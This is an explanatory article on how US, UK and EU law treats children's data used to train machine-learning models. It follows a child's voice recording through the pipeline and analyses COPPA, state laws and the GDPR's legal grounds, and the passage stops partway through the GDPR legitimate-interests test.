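# Children's Data in Machine Learning: Consent, Data Minimisation and the Rules for Minors

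## What counts as a child's data, and why is it treated differently?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than written rules. Developers adjust a program, called a model, until its outputs fit a large collection of text, images or sound. Many of those examples come from people under 18. Children talk to smart speakers and toys, type into chatbots, hand in schoolwork through online platforms and appear in photographs their relatives post. Developers can train models on all of this data.

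Much of the legal debate concerns the rules of three jurisdictions. In the United States, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, enforces it through its COPPA Rule. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers people of all ages and includes a few provisions on children. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the Union and has an Age Appropriate Design Code for online services that children are likely to use. "Minor" usually means anyone under 18, but the definition of "child" varies. COPPA defines a child as someone under 13, while the UK code covers everyone under 18.

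### One recording, from microphone to deletion

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a seven-year-old reads a page of a story aloud to a reading app on a tablet. The app uses speech recognition to catch her mistakes, and the company behind it wants to use her recording to improve the recogniser.

At collection, the tablet records her voice as an audio file and sends it to the company's servers, and it may keep a copy for a while. The file arrives with an account name, a device number, an internet address and a time. The recording may also capture more than the story, such as her mother calling her by name from the next room, or the girl breaking off to tell the app which school she goes to.

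The company probably rents the servers where it stores the file, so a cloud provider now has the file too, along with backups. A careful engineer will replace the girl's name with a code at this point. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, which means that nobody can attribute the data to a particular person without additional information, which the company must keep separately. The company still has that information, so it can identify the girl by looking up her code.

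Someone then has to label the recording, because a recogniser learns to spot reading errors from examples that a person has already marked. Workers, often at an outside firm, listen to the file, type out what the child said and flag the words she skipped. This adds a transcript to the recording and means that a stranger has heard her voice. The labels can also reveal personal details if a worker notes a stammer or a regional accent.

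During training, software converts the sound into numbers that describe its frequencies over time. The training program compares the model's predicted transcript with the human one and adjusts the model's internal values, its parameters, to reduce the difference, repeating this over a great many recordings. The process leaves by-products on the company's machines: converted audio, temporary files and saved intermediate versions of the model. The parameters are not a recording, but a model can memorise particular training examples. In *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) count this among the main privacy risks of language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. They also point out that a user's data may end up spread across parameters and by-products, with no single record to find.

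Developers hold back some recordings to measure the model's errors on voices that were not in its training data. If the girl's recording is in this test set, it may be kept longer than the others, since a test set is most useful when it stays the same from year to year. Teams sometimes share test sets with outside researchers, which creates more copies.

The company deploys the finished model on its servers or on other families' tablets. Anything the model has memorised goes with it, even though the company does not ship the recording. The app collects more data when the girl reads another page the next day.

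Finally, suppose her father asks the company to delete everything. Someone then has to delete her data from the tablet, the servers, the backups, the labelling firm, the converted audio, the test set and any research partner. Under COPPA, deleting information means removing it so that it is not in retrievable form and nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. That standard is workable for an audio file but much harder to apply to model parameters that the file helped to set.

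### The legal vocabulary

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person can be identified indirectly, through a location, an online identifier or a physical or social characteristic. The girl's recording is clearly personal data as long as the company can link it to her account. If the company cut every link, it would still be personal data if her voice or words could identify her.

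COPPA uses a narrower term, "personal information", and defines it mostly by a list. The text in force, in the eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions* (the eCFR is the US government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), includes names, street addresses, phone numbers, identifiers that can be used to recognise a user over time and across different sites, and any photograph, video or audio file with a child's image or voice. The recording is on the list because it contains her voice, whether or not a listener could name her.

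The two systems also differ in how they treat voiceprints, which are numerical summaries of a voice that software can use to recognise the speaker. The GDPR applies its strictest rules on biometric data only when the purpose of processing is to identify someone uniquely. Since 2025, COPPA's list has included biometric identifiers that "can be used" for automated or semi-automated recognition. Industry groups wanted "is used" instead. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which explains the amendments, rejects that wording because it could give companies more freedom to collect sensitive data and keep it for later, and because it would be hard to enforce. The agency did drop its proposal to list all "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data", because some of that data cannot currently be used to identify or contact anyone. A measurement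 of the girl's reading speed therefore does not count as a biometric identifier, although a voiceprint does.

Under the GDPR, the controller is responsible for all these copies. The controller is the person or body that determines why and how to process the data, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Here the app company is the controller, and the cloud provider and the labelling firm are processors. If the labelling firm kept the recordings to train its own product, it would become a controller for that use because it would be choosing the purpose. COPPA's nearest equivalent is the operator, who runs a commercial website or online service and collects or maintains users' personal information, directly or through a service provider. Most non-profit organisations fall outside that definition, so a charity running the same reading app in Ohio could have no obligations under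 COPPA. If a charity ran the app in Belgium, it would be a controller under the GDPR, just as a company would.

Purpose limitation is one of the two GDPR principles that affect machine learning most. It means that a controller who collects data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. The girl's parents signed up for reading practice, and building a general speech recogniser to sell to other companies is a different purpose. If neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use, the company must judge whether it is compatible by considering the link between the two purposes, its relationship with the family, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the child and the safeguards in place. The rule is less strict for scientific research and statistics, subject to safeguards.

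Data minimisation means using only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. For the reading app, this means asking whether the model needs her date of birth or only her school year, and whether the company can discard the audio once it has the transcript. For a speech recogniser, it probably can't do so before training ends. Under COPPA's similar but narrower rules, an operator may not make a child hand over more information than an activity reasonably requires, and may keep it only for as long as needed for the purpose of collection.

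Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests, which allow necessary processing unless the person's interests outweigh those of the controller. The regulation requires controllers to take particular care in that weighing when the person is a child, but it does not rule the ground out. COPPA instead requires a parent's permission by default, with a list of exceptions.

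### Data from a child, about a child, and inferred by a model

The girl herself gave the app her recording. A developer could also learn about her from a photograph her father posted, a spreadsheet of reading scores her school uploaded, or a model's guess that she has dyslexia. She may not have been involved in any of these, and the laws treat them quite differently.

COPPA's coverage depends on who supplied the information. *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, by Federal Trade Commission staff, states that the law does not apply to information about children that a company collects online from parents or other adults, though it does apply to what a child reveals about her parents and friends. A photograph of a seven-year-old is therefore personal information under COPPA if she uploads it to a drawing app for children, but not if her father posts the same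 photograph on his own social media account. This is a large gap for machine learning, because adults will have posted most of the pictures that developers gather from the open web. The school's spreadsheet also comes from adults, and a separate US statute, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, deals with education records.

Under the GDPR, information relating to an identifiable child is personal data whoever supplied it. The regulation exempts a person's purely personal or household activity, such as a father keeping photographs in a family album. The exemption does not extend to a company that copies those photographs into a training set.

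Inferences are the hardest case. If the reading model predicts that the girl is two years behind her classmates, and the company stores the prediction with her account, that prediction is personal data in the European Union. Making it is very likely "profiling", the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A prediction of dyslexia may also be health data, which a controller may process only under a few exceptions, such as explicit consent.

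In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission considered this question during its review. A consumer group asked it to declare that inferences are information "concerning the child", so that parents could learn of them and delete them. Several companies and trade groups asked for the opposite. The agency did not change the wording. It agreed that inferred data can be sensitive, but concluded that inferences from sources other than a child cannot be personal information, because Congress regulated only collection from a child. This is a sound reading of the statute, but it leaves much commercial profiling outside its scope. It also leaves the girl's case unresolved. Her reading level is inferred from a recording she supplied, so the agency's reason for exclusion does not apply, but the agency did not state that such an inference is covered.

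Some state attorneys general wanted COPPA to cover cartoon avatars that software generates from a child's face, even when the company never receives the photograph. The agency declined because it lacked evidence that avatars identify individuals. It noted that COPPA does cover an avatar once an operator collects it from a child and combines it with another listed identifier.

### Where the age lines fall

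| Law | Age limit | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | Under 13 | Operators need a parent's permission before collecting personal information online, with exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 8 (EU) | Under 16, or a lower limit down to 13 if a country so chooses | A parent must give or authorise consent, where an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent |
| UK GDPR, Article 8 | Under 13 | The same |
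| UK Age Appropriate Design Code | Under 18 | Services likely to be used by children should meet the code's design standards |

A 14-year-old is therefore outside COPPA. In the UK she can consent for herself and is still covered by the design code, while in an EU country that has kept the limit at 16 she needs a parent's consent. The Article 8 ages apply only when a company relies on consent, not when it relies on legitimate interests, so they do not set a minimum age for appearing in training data.

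Article 8 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), as amended, now lets ministers set the British age anywhere from 13 to 16, and set different ages for different services. The law firm Stevens & Bolton traces the change to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. Ministers have not used the power to raise the age. *Government confirms further online safety measures for young people*, a note by Coogan Jobes (2026) for the advertising trade body IAB UK, reports that the government decided in July not to raise it "at this stage". The government's planned ban on social media for under-16s, due in spring 2027, is a separate measure about access to services.

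### Reasons for special treatment

The reason usually given first is that children understand less of what they are agreeing to. Federal Trade Commission staff say Congress stopped at 13 because younger children are especially vulnerable to marketers and may not grasp what online collection involves. The recitals of the GDPR, its explanatory preamble, contain a similar argument. Addae and colleagues add that designers make some chatbots seem friendly and trustworthy, which can lead children to disclose more. Few adults could describe what happens to their voice recordings either, which weakens the argument, but an adult who clicks "agree" without reading is at least the person who lives with the result.

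A seven-year-old depends on adults to choose her school, buy her tablet and set up her accounts, and she can't choose alternatives herself. Her protection rests on their judgement, but Addae and colleagues note that parents often lack the information to exercise it. A rule that only moves the decision from child to parent doesn't give parents that information.

Children also have more years ahead of them in which their data could harm them. The Federal Trade Commission relied on this when it added biometric identifiers to the COPPA list, reasoning that they are generally impossible to change and that their misuse could affect a child for the rest of her life. Commenters had warned of deepfakes, including sexual abuse imagery. The point about permanence is stronger for DNA and fingerprints than for voices, which change a good deal at puberty, but a childhood recording could still embarrass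 her at 20. Unlike the argument from children's limited understanding, the argument from long-term harm barely weakens as a child grows up. It supports collecting less data and deleting it sooner, regardless of who gave permission.

The broadest reason for treating children's data differently comes from the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026), a UN News article reprinted by Global Issues, describes it as the world's most widely ratified human rights treaty, though the United States has signed but not ratified it. *Advancing the safety of children and the protection of their personal data* (2025), from Ireland's media and data protection regulators, Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission, summarises the relevant rule, which is that children's best interests must be "a primary consideration" in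 any action that concerns them. The word "a" means that other considerations can still prevail, but the duty falls on whoever takes the action, and a parent's signature does not discharge it. The Convention also contains little technical detail. *Policy spotlight on AI* (2025), from Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office, notes that the UN committee overseeing the Convention has no specific guidance on AI, though its general comment on the digital environment applies.

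The same Convention complicates the case for parental control, because it gives children a right to express their views and to have adults give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission describe good parental controls as ones that respect children's "agency and privacy", which means privacy from parents as well as from companies. COPPA, by contrast, mainly aims to put parents in charge, and it entitles them to review what an operator has collected. That seems right for a seven-year-old's reading practice, but less so for a 12-year-old's questions to a chatbot about her sexuality or about violence at home.

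The parental consent requirement in Article 8 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* does not apply to preventive or counselling services, such as a helpline used by a 12-year-old. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's plan for the social media ban, acknowledges that children's "ability and right to make more autonomous decisions" grows with age. It uses this point to justify lighter, adjustable defaults for 16- and 17-year-olds, but not to let 15-year-olds decide about social media for themselves.

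The Ombudsman for Children's Office reviewed consultations in Ireland and abroad and found that children want a say in how adults govern AI and want the state to regulate companies more actively.

A law could respect children's growing maturity by dropping fixed ages. Addae and colleagues explain that Canada's federal privacy law has none. Consent must be meaningful, and whether a child can give it depends on her maturity and her ability to understand the consequences. Addae and colleagues regard this as flexible but ambiguous for AI products, where a child's capacity is hard to determine. A teacher or doctor can judge the maturity of an individual 12-year-old, but an app company with a million users usually has at most a date of birth, which may be false.

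## When does US law require permission to train on a child's data?

The COPPA Rule has no provision written for machine learning. It regulates what operators do with personal information that they collect online from children under 13, and training a model is one such use. Whether a company needs a parent's permission depends on whether COPPA covers its service, whether the data came from the child, and whether the company trains the model itself or gives the data to someone else. For the seven-year-old's reading app and some similar cases, the answers are roughly these:

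| What a company does | Permission under COPPA |
|---|---|
| Answers a child's spoken request and deletes the audio at once | None, if it collects nothing else personal, but it must post a notice online |
| Keeps children's recordings to train its own model | A parent's consent, after a notice that mentions this use |
| Uses an outside speech service only to mark the child's reading | The same parental consent is enough, and the outside company must give written security assurances |
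| Gives recordings to another company to train that company's model | A separate parental consent, which the company may not make a condition of using the app |
| Copies photographs of children that adults have posted | None |

### Which companies COPPA covers

COPPA covers any commercial service directed to children, even if the operator knows nothing about individual users. A reading app for seven-year-olds is clearly directed to children, so its operator must treat every user as a child. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers the whole service, including its subject matter, animated characters, music and advertising. In the 2025 amendments, the FTC listed more evidence it may use, such as marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people on similar services. Companies objected that they do not control reviews and that a competitor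 could post false ones. The FTC kept the list but accepted that reviews may carry little weight.

The Rule calls services that appeal to children but aren't aimed mainly at them "mixed audience". Their operators may ask visitors their age, in a neutral way, before collecting other information. They may then apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13, so a ten-year-old who claims to be 13 or older loses the protection.

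COPPA applies to a general-audience service, such as most chatbots, only when the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. The FTC does not require these operators to investigate their users' ages. A chatbot company can therefore train on an 11-year-old's conversations without breaching COPPA, provided it does not know her age. It is less clear whether the company has actual knowledge if she types that she is in fifth grade and only software reads the message.

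Developers also get data from other companies. A developer that collects data directly from users of another company's children's app, for example through code embedded in the app, is liable if it knows that the app is for children. In 2024 the FTC proposed deleting the word "directly" so that the Rule would also apply to companies that knowingly receive such data second-hand. It dropped the proposal, partly because a company with no relationship to the family would struggle to notify parents and get their consent. However, it added that advertising companies are liable if they receive a signal marking the data as a child's, because the signal gives them actual knowledge. The same reasoning could apply to a developer who buys a dataset labelled "children's speech, ages 5 to 8", but COPPA defines an operator by the information it collects or maintains about users of its own service, and a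 buyer of data doesn't fit that definition well.

### What a covered operator must do

Some of the present duties come from amendments that the FTC published on 22 April 2025. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

An operator must send parents a direct notice and post a fuller one online. The direct notice must list the information the operator intends to collect from the child. Since the amendments, it must also explain how the operator will use that information, which third parties will receive it and why. The direct notice may identify those third parties by name or category, but the online notice must give both. Some advocates wanted operators to match each item of data to its use, but the FTC declined to require this because it thought it could make notices too complex for parents to follow. A parent may therefore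 learn that an app collects voice recordings and that its operator trains models, without learning whether the operator uses the recordings for training.

The operator must obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information, unless an exception applies. The Rule lists accepted ways of checking that the person consenting is the parent. An operator must ask again if it makes a material change to practices a parent has already accepted. A company that collected recordings for reading practice and later decides to train a general speech recogniser on them has very probably made such a change.

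**Access and deletion.** A parent may ask what kinds of information the operator has collected, review the child's data, refuse further use or collection, and direct the operator to delete the data. If the parent refuses, the operator may end the child's access to the service, subject to the limits on excess collection discussed below.

**Security.** The amendments require a written security programme, with a named employee in charge, a risk assessment at least once a year and regular tests of the safeguards. Before releasing children's data to a contractor, the operator must take reasonable steps to check that the contractor can protect the data, and must get written assurances. An email or the contractor's standard terms can be enough. The FTC chose not to prescribe particular safeguards, such as encryption, because operators vary in size and in the sensitivity of their data. It estimates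 that the Rule applies to about 6,140 operators, at least 94% of them small businesses.

The amended Rule expressly forbids operators from keeping a child's information indefinitely. An operator must also publish a written policy stating why it collects the data, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it.

### Giving a child's data to another company for training

The older version of § 312.5(a)(2) required operators to let parents accept the collection and use of a child's data while refusing its disclosure to third parties. The amended version also requires operators to get separate verifiable consent for that disclosure, unless the disclosure is "integral to the website or online service".

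Commenters disagreed about which disclosures should count as integral. Consumer Reports gave the example of a video game platform that must pass some data to an outside brand to load the brand's virtual world. A large game developer advised the FTC not to define the word, arguing that any definition would be too narrow or too vague. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and Common Sense Media asked the agency to exclude disclosures for AI training. The FTC decided that a disclosure is integral if the operator needs it to provide the product or service that the consumer asked for. It then stated that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral, and neither are sales of data or disclosures for advertising.

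This is the clearest statement on AI training in the agency's explanation of the amendments. But it is the agency's interpretation of the word "integral" and does not appear in the Rule's text, so a court could read the word differently. It also concerns only disclosure, so it does not settle whether a company may train its own model.

The parent must give this consent through an affirmative action separate from their consent to collection and use. Several trade groups warned that a second request would tire parents into clicking without reading. The FTC therefore let operators put both requests in the same sign-up process, for example with an additional unticked box, or ask later, when the child first tries a feature that shares data. It rejected designs that mislead or pressure parents. It also said that an operator cannot avoid the requirement by calling the arrangement a partnership or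 by using a "data clean room", a controlled system in which companies match their datasets.

Many apps need to send data to outside companies to function. Under the Rule, an outside company is not a third party if it uses the data only to support the app's internal operations. The reading app's company needs no separate consent to send a recording to a speech service that returns a transcript and keeps nothing. It does need the parent's separate consent if the service also keeps the recording to improve its own recogniser, because the service is then a third party. An app developer who adds a commercial AI model to a children's product therefore has to check whether the supplier trains on the data it receives.

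It is harder to say whether the firm that labels recordings for the app company's own training is a third party. It is not if that training counts as support for the app's internal operations. But training a recogniser to sell elsewhere is difficult to describe as support for the reading app. Sending recordings to the labelling firm could then be a disclosure for AI development that requires separate consent, even though the firm works only on the company's instructions.

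### Why the FTC dropped the words about access

Under the 2024 proposal for § 312.5(a)(2), an operator also could not "condition access to the website or online service on such consent". The final text omits this clause. A reader could easily take the omission to mean that a company may now turn away a child whose parent refuses to let it share the child's data for AI training.

The FTC gave the opposite explanation, writing that it was dropping the words "to clarify that operators' obligations remain the same". When it first proposed the Rule in 1999, it had said that this section would stop operators from making a child's participation depend on consent to third-party disclosure. Adding the words in 2025 could have suggested that the prohibition was new.

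This reading of the section makes sense, because a parent who loses the service by refusing disclosure has not really had the option that the section guarantees. But it is an odd way to make a rule clearer, since a parent or small developer who reads only the Rule will not find the prohibition there and has to know about an explanation from 1999.

### Training the operator's own model

If the reading company trains its own recogniser and never releases the recordings, it does not need separate consent, because it has disclosed nothing to a third party. It still needs ordinary parental consent, since training is a use of personal information. The direct notice must explain how the company intends to use the information, so a notice that mentions only reading practice would not cover training.

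Under COPPA, a parent can refuse to let a reading app's company share a child's recordings and still keep the app. The parent has no similar right to keep the app while refusing in-house training. They can object to further use later, but the company may then close the child's account. Large companies that can build their own models therefore face a lighter consent requirement than small ones that would have to send the data to another company.

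#### Can the company avoid asking a parent?

The Rule's exception for "support for the internal operations" of a service covers only persistent identifiers, such as a cookie number or device number that allows a service to recognise the same user over time. The operator may use the identifier only for listed activities such as fixing faults, security and personalising content. It may not collect any other personal information under the exception, including a voice recording or photograph of a child.

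A recommendation system is a closer case. State attorneys general asked the FTC to exclude personalisation based on what children search for, buy and watch. The FTC declined, so an operator can probably use identifiers to tune recommendations within its own service without asking parents. It may not use them to build a profile of a specific individual beyond what the listed activities allow, or for any other purpose, such as training a model for a different product.

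An operator also needs no parental consent to collect an audio file of a child's voice if the operator collects no other personal information with it, uses the file only to answer the child's specific request, does not disclose it and deletes it immediately afterwards. For example, a child might say the name of a cartoon instead of typing it. The amendments added this exception to the Rule, following a policy the agency announced in 2017. Keeping the file for training breaks two of the conditions, because the company would be using it for another purpose and delaying its deletion.

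The FTC refused to create a similar exception for biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates. Industry commenters had argued that prompt deletion would make it safe to use them for security or age checks. Opponents replied that outsiders would struggle to verify the deletion and that even brief storage exposes data to theft. The FTC decided that the benefit of protecting such sensitive data outweighed the burden of asking parents. An operator whose training program extracts voiceprints from children's recordings must therefore notify parents and get their consent, however quickly it deletes the voiceprints.

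#### How much may it collect?

Section 312.7 bans companies from demanding more information than an activity reasonably requires. The FTC calls this an outright prohibition, so a parent's consent does not lift it. The reading company could not require the girl to record 20 extra sentences, or to state her home town so that it can study accents, if the reading exercise works without them.

Section 312.7 is much less useful against reuse, because it limits what an operator may demand from a child, while the objection to training is usually about what happens to data the operator had good reason to collect. For example, a reading app needs to record a girl reading aloud to detect her mistakes. If the company later trains on that recording, it doesn't require her to disclose anything more.

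Advocates wanted the FTC to widen § 312.7. Common Sense Media argued that companies should de-identify and aggregate most, if not all, of the children's data they use for machine learning. Mental Health America wanted an explicit ban on collecting, using or keeping a child's information unless it is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose of collection. The FTC considered defining "activity" to include an entire website or service, but some commenters feared that this would also prohibit targeted advertising that parents had agreed to. The FTC left § 312.7 unchanged and said it had not intended to ban such advertising.

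#### How long may it keep the data?

The retention rule in § 312.10 is the best indication of how the agency views in-house training. The 2024 draft would have let operators keep children's information only for the specific purposes for which they collected it, "and not for a secondary purpose". The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether improving products would count as a secondary purpose.

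The FTC replied that an operator may collect information for several purposes, including to improve its service, if it states each purpose, the business need and a timeframe for deletion in its online notice. It had used "secondary purpose" to mean any purpose the operator had not disclosed. It removed the words because they had caused confusion and, in the FTC's view, added nothing.

A company can therefore probably make model training one of its original purposes if it tells parents and gets their consent. The main restrictions are then disclosure and the deletion date. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had proposed a stricter test, allowing retention only as long as "reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the service requested". Under that test, a company would have struggled to justify keeping old recordings for a new model, since the child's reading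 practice does not depend on them. The agency declined to adopt the test because it considered the Rule's existing limits on collection and retention sufficient.

Businesses asked the FTC for permission to keep some children's data indefinitely, for instance to preserve game scores or serve families with lifetime subscriptions, and the FTC refused. An operator with a business need may keep data for a specific period after a child last uses its service. A developer who wants to keep a test set of children's voices for comparison with future models therefore has to choose and justify an end date, rather than an open-ended condition such as "until our models stop improving."

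### Data that COPPA does not reach

COPPA gives parents no control over training data that adults supplied, such as the photograph that the girl's father posted. If an operator lets a child publish personal information, however, the operator has disclosed it, and has to deal with parental consent. Under the Rule, the public is among the third parties that the operator must mention in its notice. A developer who later scrapes (automatically copies) the page usually has no relationship with the child, who is not a user of the developer's service, and may not know that a given sentence came from a ten-year-old. Most scraping of this kind appears to fall outside COPPA under the Rule's definitions. The FTC can still use its general powers to bring cases against unfair or deceptive practices, but those powers do not give parents a right to be asked first.

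Teenagers' recordings and chats also fall outside COPPA, even on an app designed for children.

### What state laws add

Congress has not passed any of several children's privacy bills. According to *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, states are filling the gap with laws on privacy, app stores and social media. Two of these laws treat training very differently.

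The California Consumer Privacy Act forbids covered businesses from selling or sharing the personal information of anyone they know to be under 16 without opt-in consent. A parent must give that consent for a child under 13, while children aged 13 to 15 give it themselves. A sale can be an exchange for something valuable other than money, so a company that gives teenagers' chats to an AI developer in return for cheaper use of its model may need their consent. "Sharing" means only passing on data for advertising based on people's activity across different services. The opt-in requirement does not apply to a company that trains its own model on data it already holds.

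New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, regulates the processing of data as well as its sale, and protects people under 18. It follows COPPA for children under 13. For older minors, an operator may process personal data only if strictly necessary for a permitted purpose or if the teenager gives informed consent. The permitted purposes include providing a service the teenager requested and running the operator's internal business, but the statute excludes research and development from internal business. Training a new model looks very much like research and development, so a company would probably need a 15-year-old's consent to use her chats for it. The request for consent must be separate from other transactions, and refusal must be the most prominent option.

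New York's law applies when an operator actually knows that a user is a minor or when its service is primarily directed to minors. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot and does not know its users' ages can therefore avoid most of these duties, much as it can under COPPA. Neither state's law gives teenagers a general right to be asked before a developer copies their public posts from another site.

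### COPPA 2.0 in Congress

The Senate passed the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026. The bill would extend COPPA's restrictions to people aged 13 to 16 unless they themselves consent to the collection of their data (The Washington Times, 2026). It would not cover 17-year-olds, whom New York's law protects.

Senator Cassidy's office, in *Cassidy Legislation to Protect Children and Teens Online Passes Senate* (2026), lists a ban on targeted advertising to children and teenagers, rules on data minimisation and an "Eraser Button" for deleting a young person's data. The minimisation rules could matter more for training than the consent rule, because a 14-year-old who wants to use a chatbot will probably accept any terms, but a strict limit on collection would apply whether or not she read them.

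By June, Loeb & Loeb described the bill as stalled. Leaders in the House of Representatives had meanwhile negotiated a separate package on children's online safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes made to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reports that they added provisions on privacy and data brokers to answer Democratic concerns. The House passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. The package lacks a "duty of care", which senators regard as essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026).

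On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Congress was still debating COPPA 2.0 that week, according to *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026), an article by Clym, which sells compliance software.

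## On what legal ground can children's data train a model in the EU?

Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent's consent only when a controller relies on consent as its legal ground for using a child's data and offers an online service directly to the child. A developer that relies on a different ground does not have to ask a parent, whatever the child's age, but must be able to defend that ground.

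Article 8 applies only when an online service is offered directly to a child and the legal basis is consent. A university laboratory that records toddlers' speech offers no online service, so Article 8 does not apply to it even if it relies on consent. The laboratory will still need a parent's signature, because a two-year-old can't consent and national law lets her parents decide for her. A company that copies photographs of children from the open web also offers those children no service, and it is very unlikely to rely on consent.

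By contrast, if the maker of the reading app from the earlier example asks for consent to train a speech recogniser on a seven-year-old's recordings, Article 8 applies, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent gave or authorised the consent.

### The grounds a developer could choose

Two of the GDPR's six legal grounds, legal obligation and the protection of someone's vital interests, hardly ever fit training a model. The other four fit to different degrees.

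| Ground | Can it support training? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, if the developer can reach the family | The family can refuse, or withdraw later |
| Contract | Rarely | The service usually works without the training |
| Public task | Sometimes, for public bodies | EU or national law must lay down the task |
| Legitimate interests | Often, for private developers | The developer must weigh the child's interests against its own |

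Consent gives a family the most control. It must be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Regulators judging whether consent is free look at whether the company made its service conditional on data use that the service doesn't need. A company that closes a child's account because her parents refuse in-house training would therefore struggle to rely on consent in the EU, although COPPA probably allows the practice. If the parents withdraw consent later, the earlier training remains lawful, but the company must stop using the recording and erase it unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Whether the company must also change or delete the trained model is a harder question.

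The contract ground covers only data use that is objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. A reading app has to process a girl's voice to mark her reading, but it can do that without using the recording to build next year's speech recogniser.

Public bodies may rely on a public task as their legal ground, but not on legitimate interests when carrying out their tasks. These rules apply to state schools when they act as controllers.

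That leaves legitimate interests as the ground most private developers use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree common positions, finalised its general guidance on this ground, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), in November 2026. The EDPB rejects any ranking of the six grounds. It warns controllers against treating legitimate interests as a last resort or choosing it automatically because it seems less demanding.

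The law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains the Board's view that consent will probably be unavailable for data scraped from the web, since the developer has no relationship with the people concerned and can rarely identify them. Publishing something online does not count as consent to scraping. A teenager with a public account has therefore not consented, but the developer may still be able to use her posts on another legal ground.

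### Health, religion and other special categories

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include data revealing ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, data about health or sexuality, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A developer needs an Article 9 exception in addition to a ground under Article 6, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. A company might therefore be able to rely on legitimate interests to train on a 15-year-old's posts in general, but it would still need an Article 9 exception to use a post about her antidepressants.

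Explicit consent is one exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, such as health data, but a scraper can't obtain it. Another exception covers research under EU or national law, with safeguards. A third covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which the Court of Justice held in its 2023 Meta judgment requires a deliberate choice to make the data accessible to the general public. A 14-year-old probably doesn't make this choice by leaving a social media account on its default settings. The exception also can't cover a mother's public post about her son's epilepsy, because the boy didn't publish it himself.

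Under the same judgment, a single sensitive item brings a whole dataset collected in bulk under the prohibition if the controller can't separate sensitive from ordinary data at collection. A strict reading of this rule would make nearly all large-scale scraping unlawful.

In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for consultation in July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) looks for a way to limit the prohibition on processing sensitive data. It relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. The Board considers that similar reasoning can be relevant to a developer who collects sensitive data incidentally and takes measures to prevent both its collection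 and its spread. It wants developers to check case by case whether the reasoning applies.

The comparison with search engines is weaker for children than for adults. An adult who searches for her own name can see the link she objects to and ask for its removal. A seven-year-old boy whose epilepsy is mentioned in a training set has no list of results to check, and he would not think to look for one. The prohibition will rarely protect him if it takes effect only on request.

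### The legitimate-interests test

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's interests or fundamental rights override them, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The EDPB divides this into three conditions, all of which a controller must meet, and expects a documented assessment before processing begins. In *Opinion 28/2024*, issued in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the Board accepted that developers can use this ground for AI models if they meet these conditions. The opinion sets no separate test for children and does not address special-category data.

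Suppose a company building a general-purpose chatbot wants to copy public posts from a discussion forum where many users are aged 13 to 17.

#### Does the company have a legitimate interest?

The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated and present rather than speculative. Most developers will meet this condition. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the scraping guidelines give chatbot development as an example, and Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* adds that even a general-purpose model with no fixed end use can qualify. A company has no legitimate interest in building an unlawful product. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

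#### Does it need the teenagers' posts?

The company must show that it can't reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. The EDPB expects scrapers to consider synthetic data first, to define precise criteria for what they collect, and to exclude sites that structurally contain certain types of data. Revera points out that indiscriminate crawling weakens the case for necessity.

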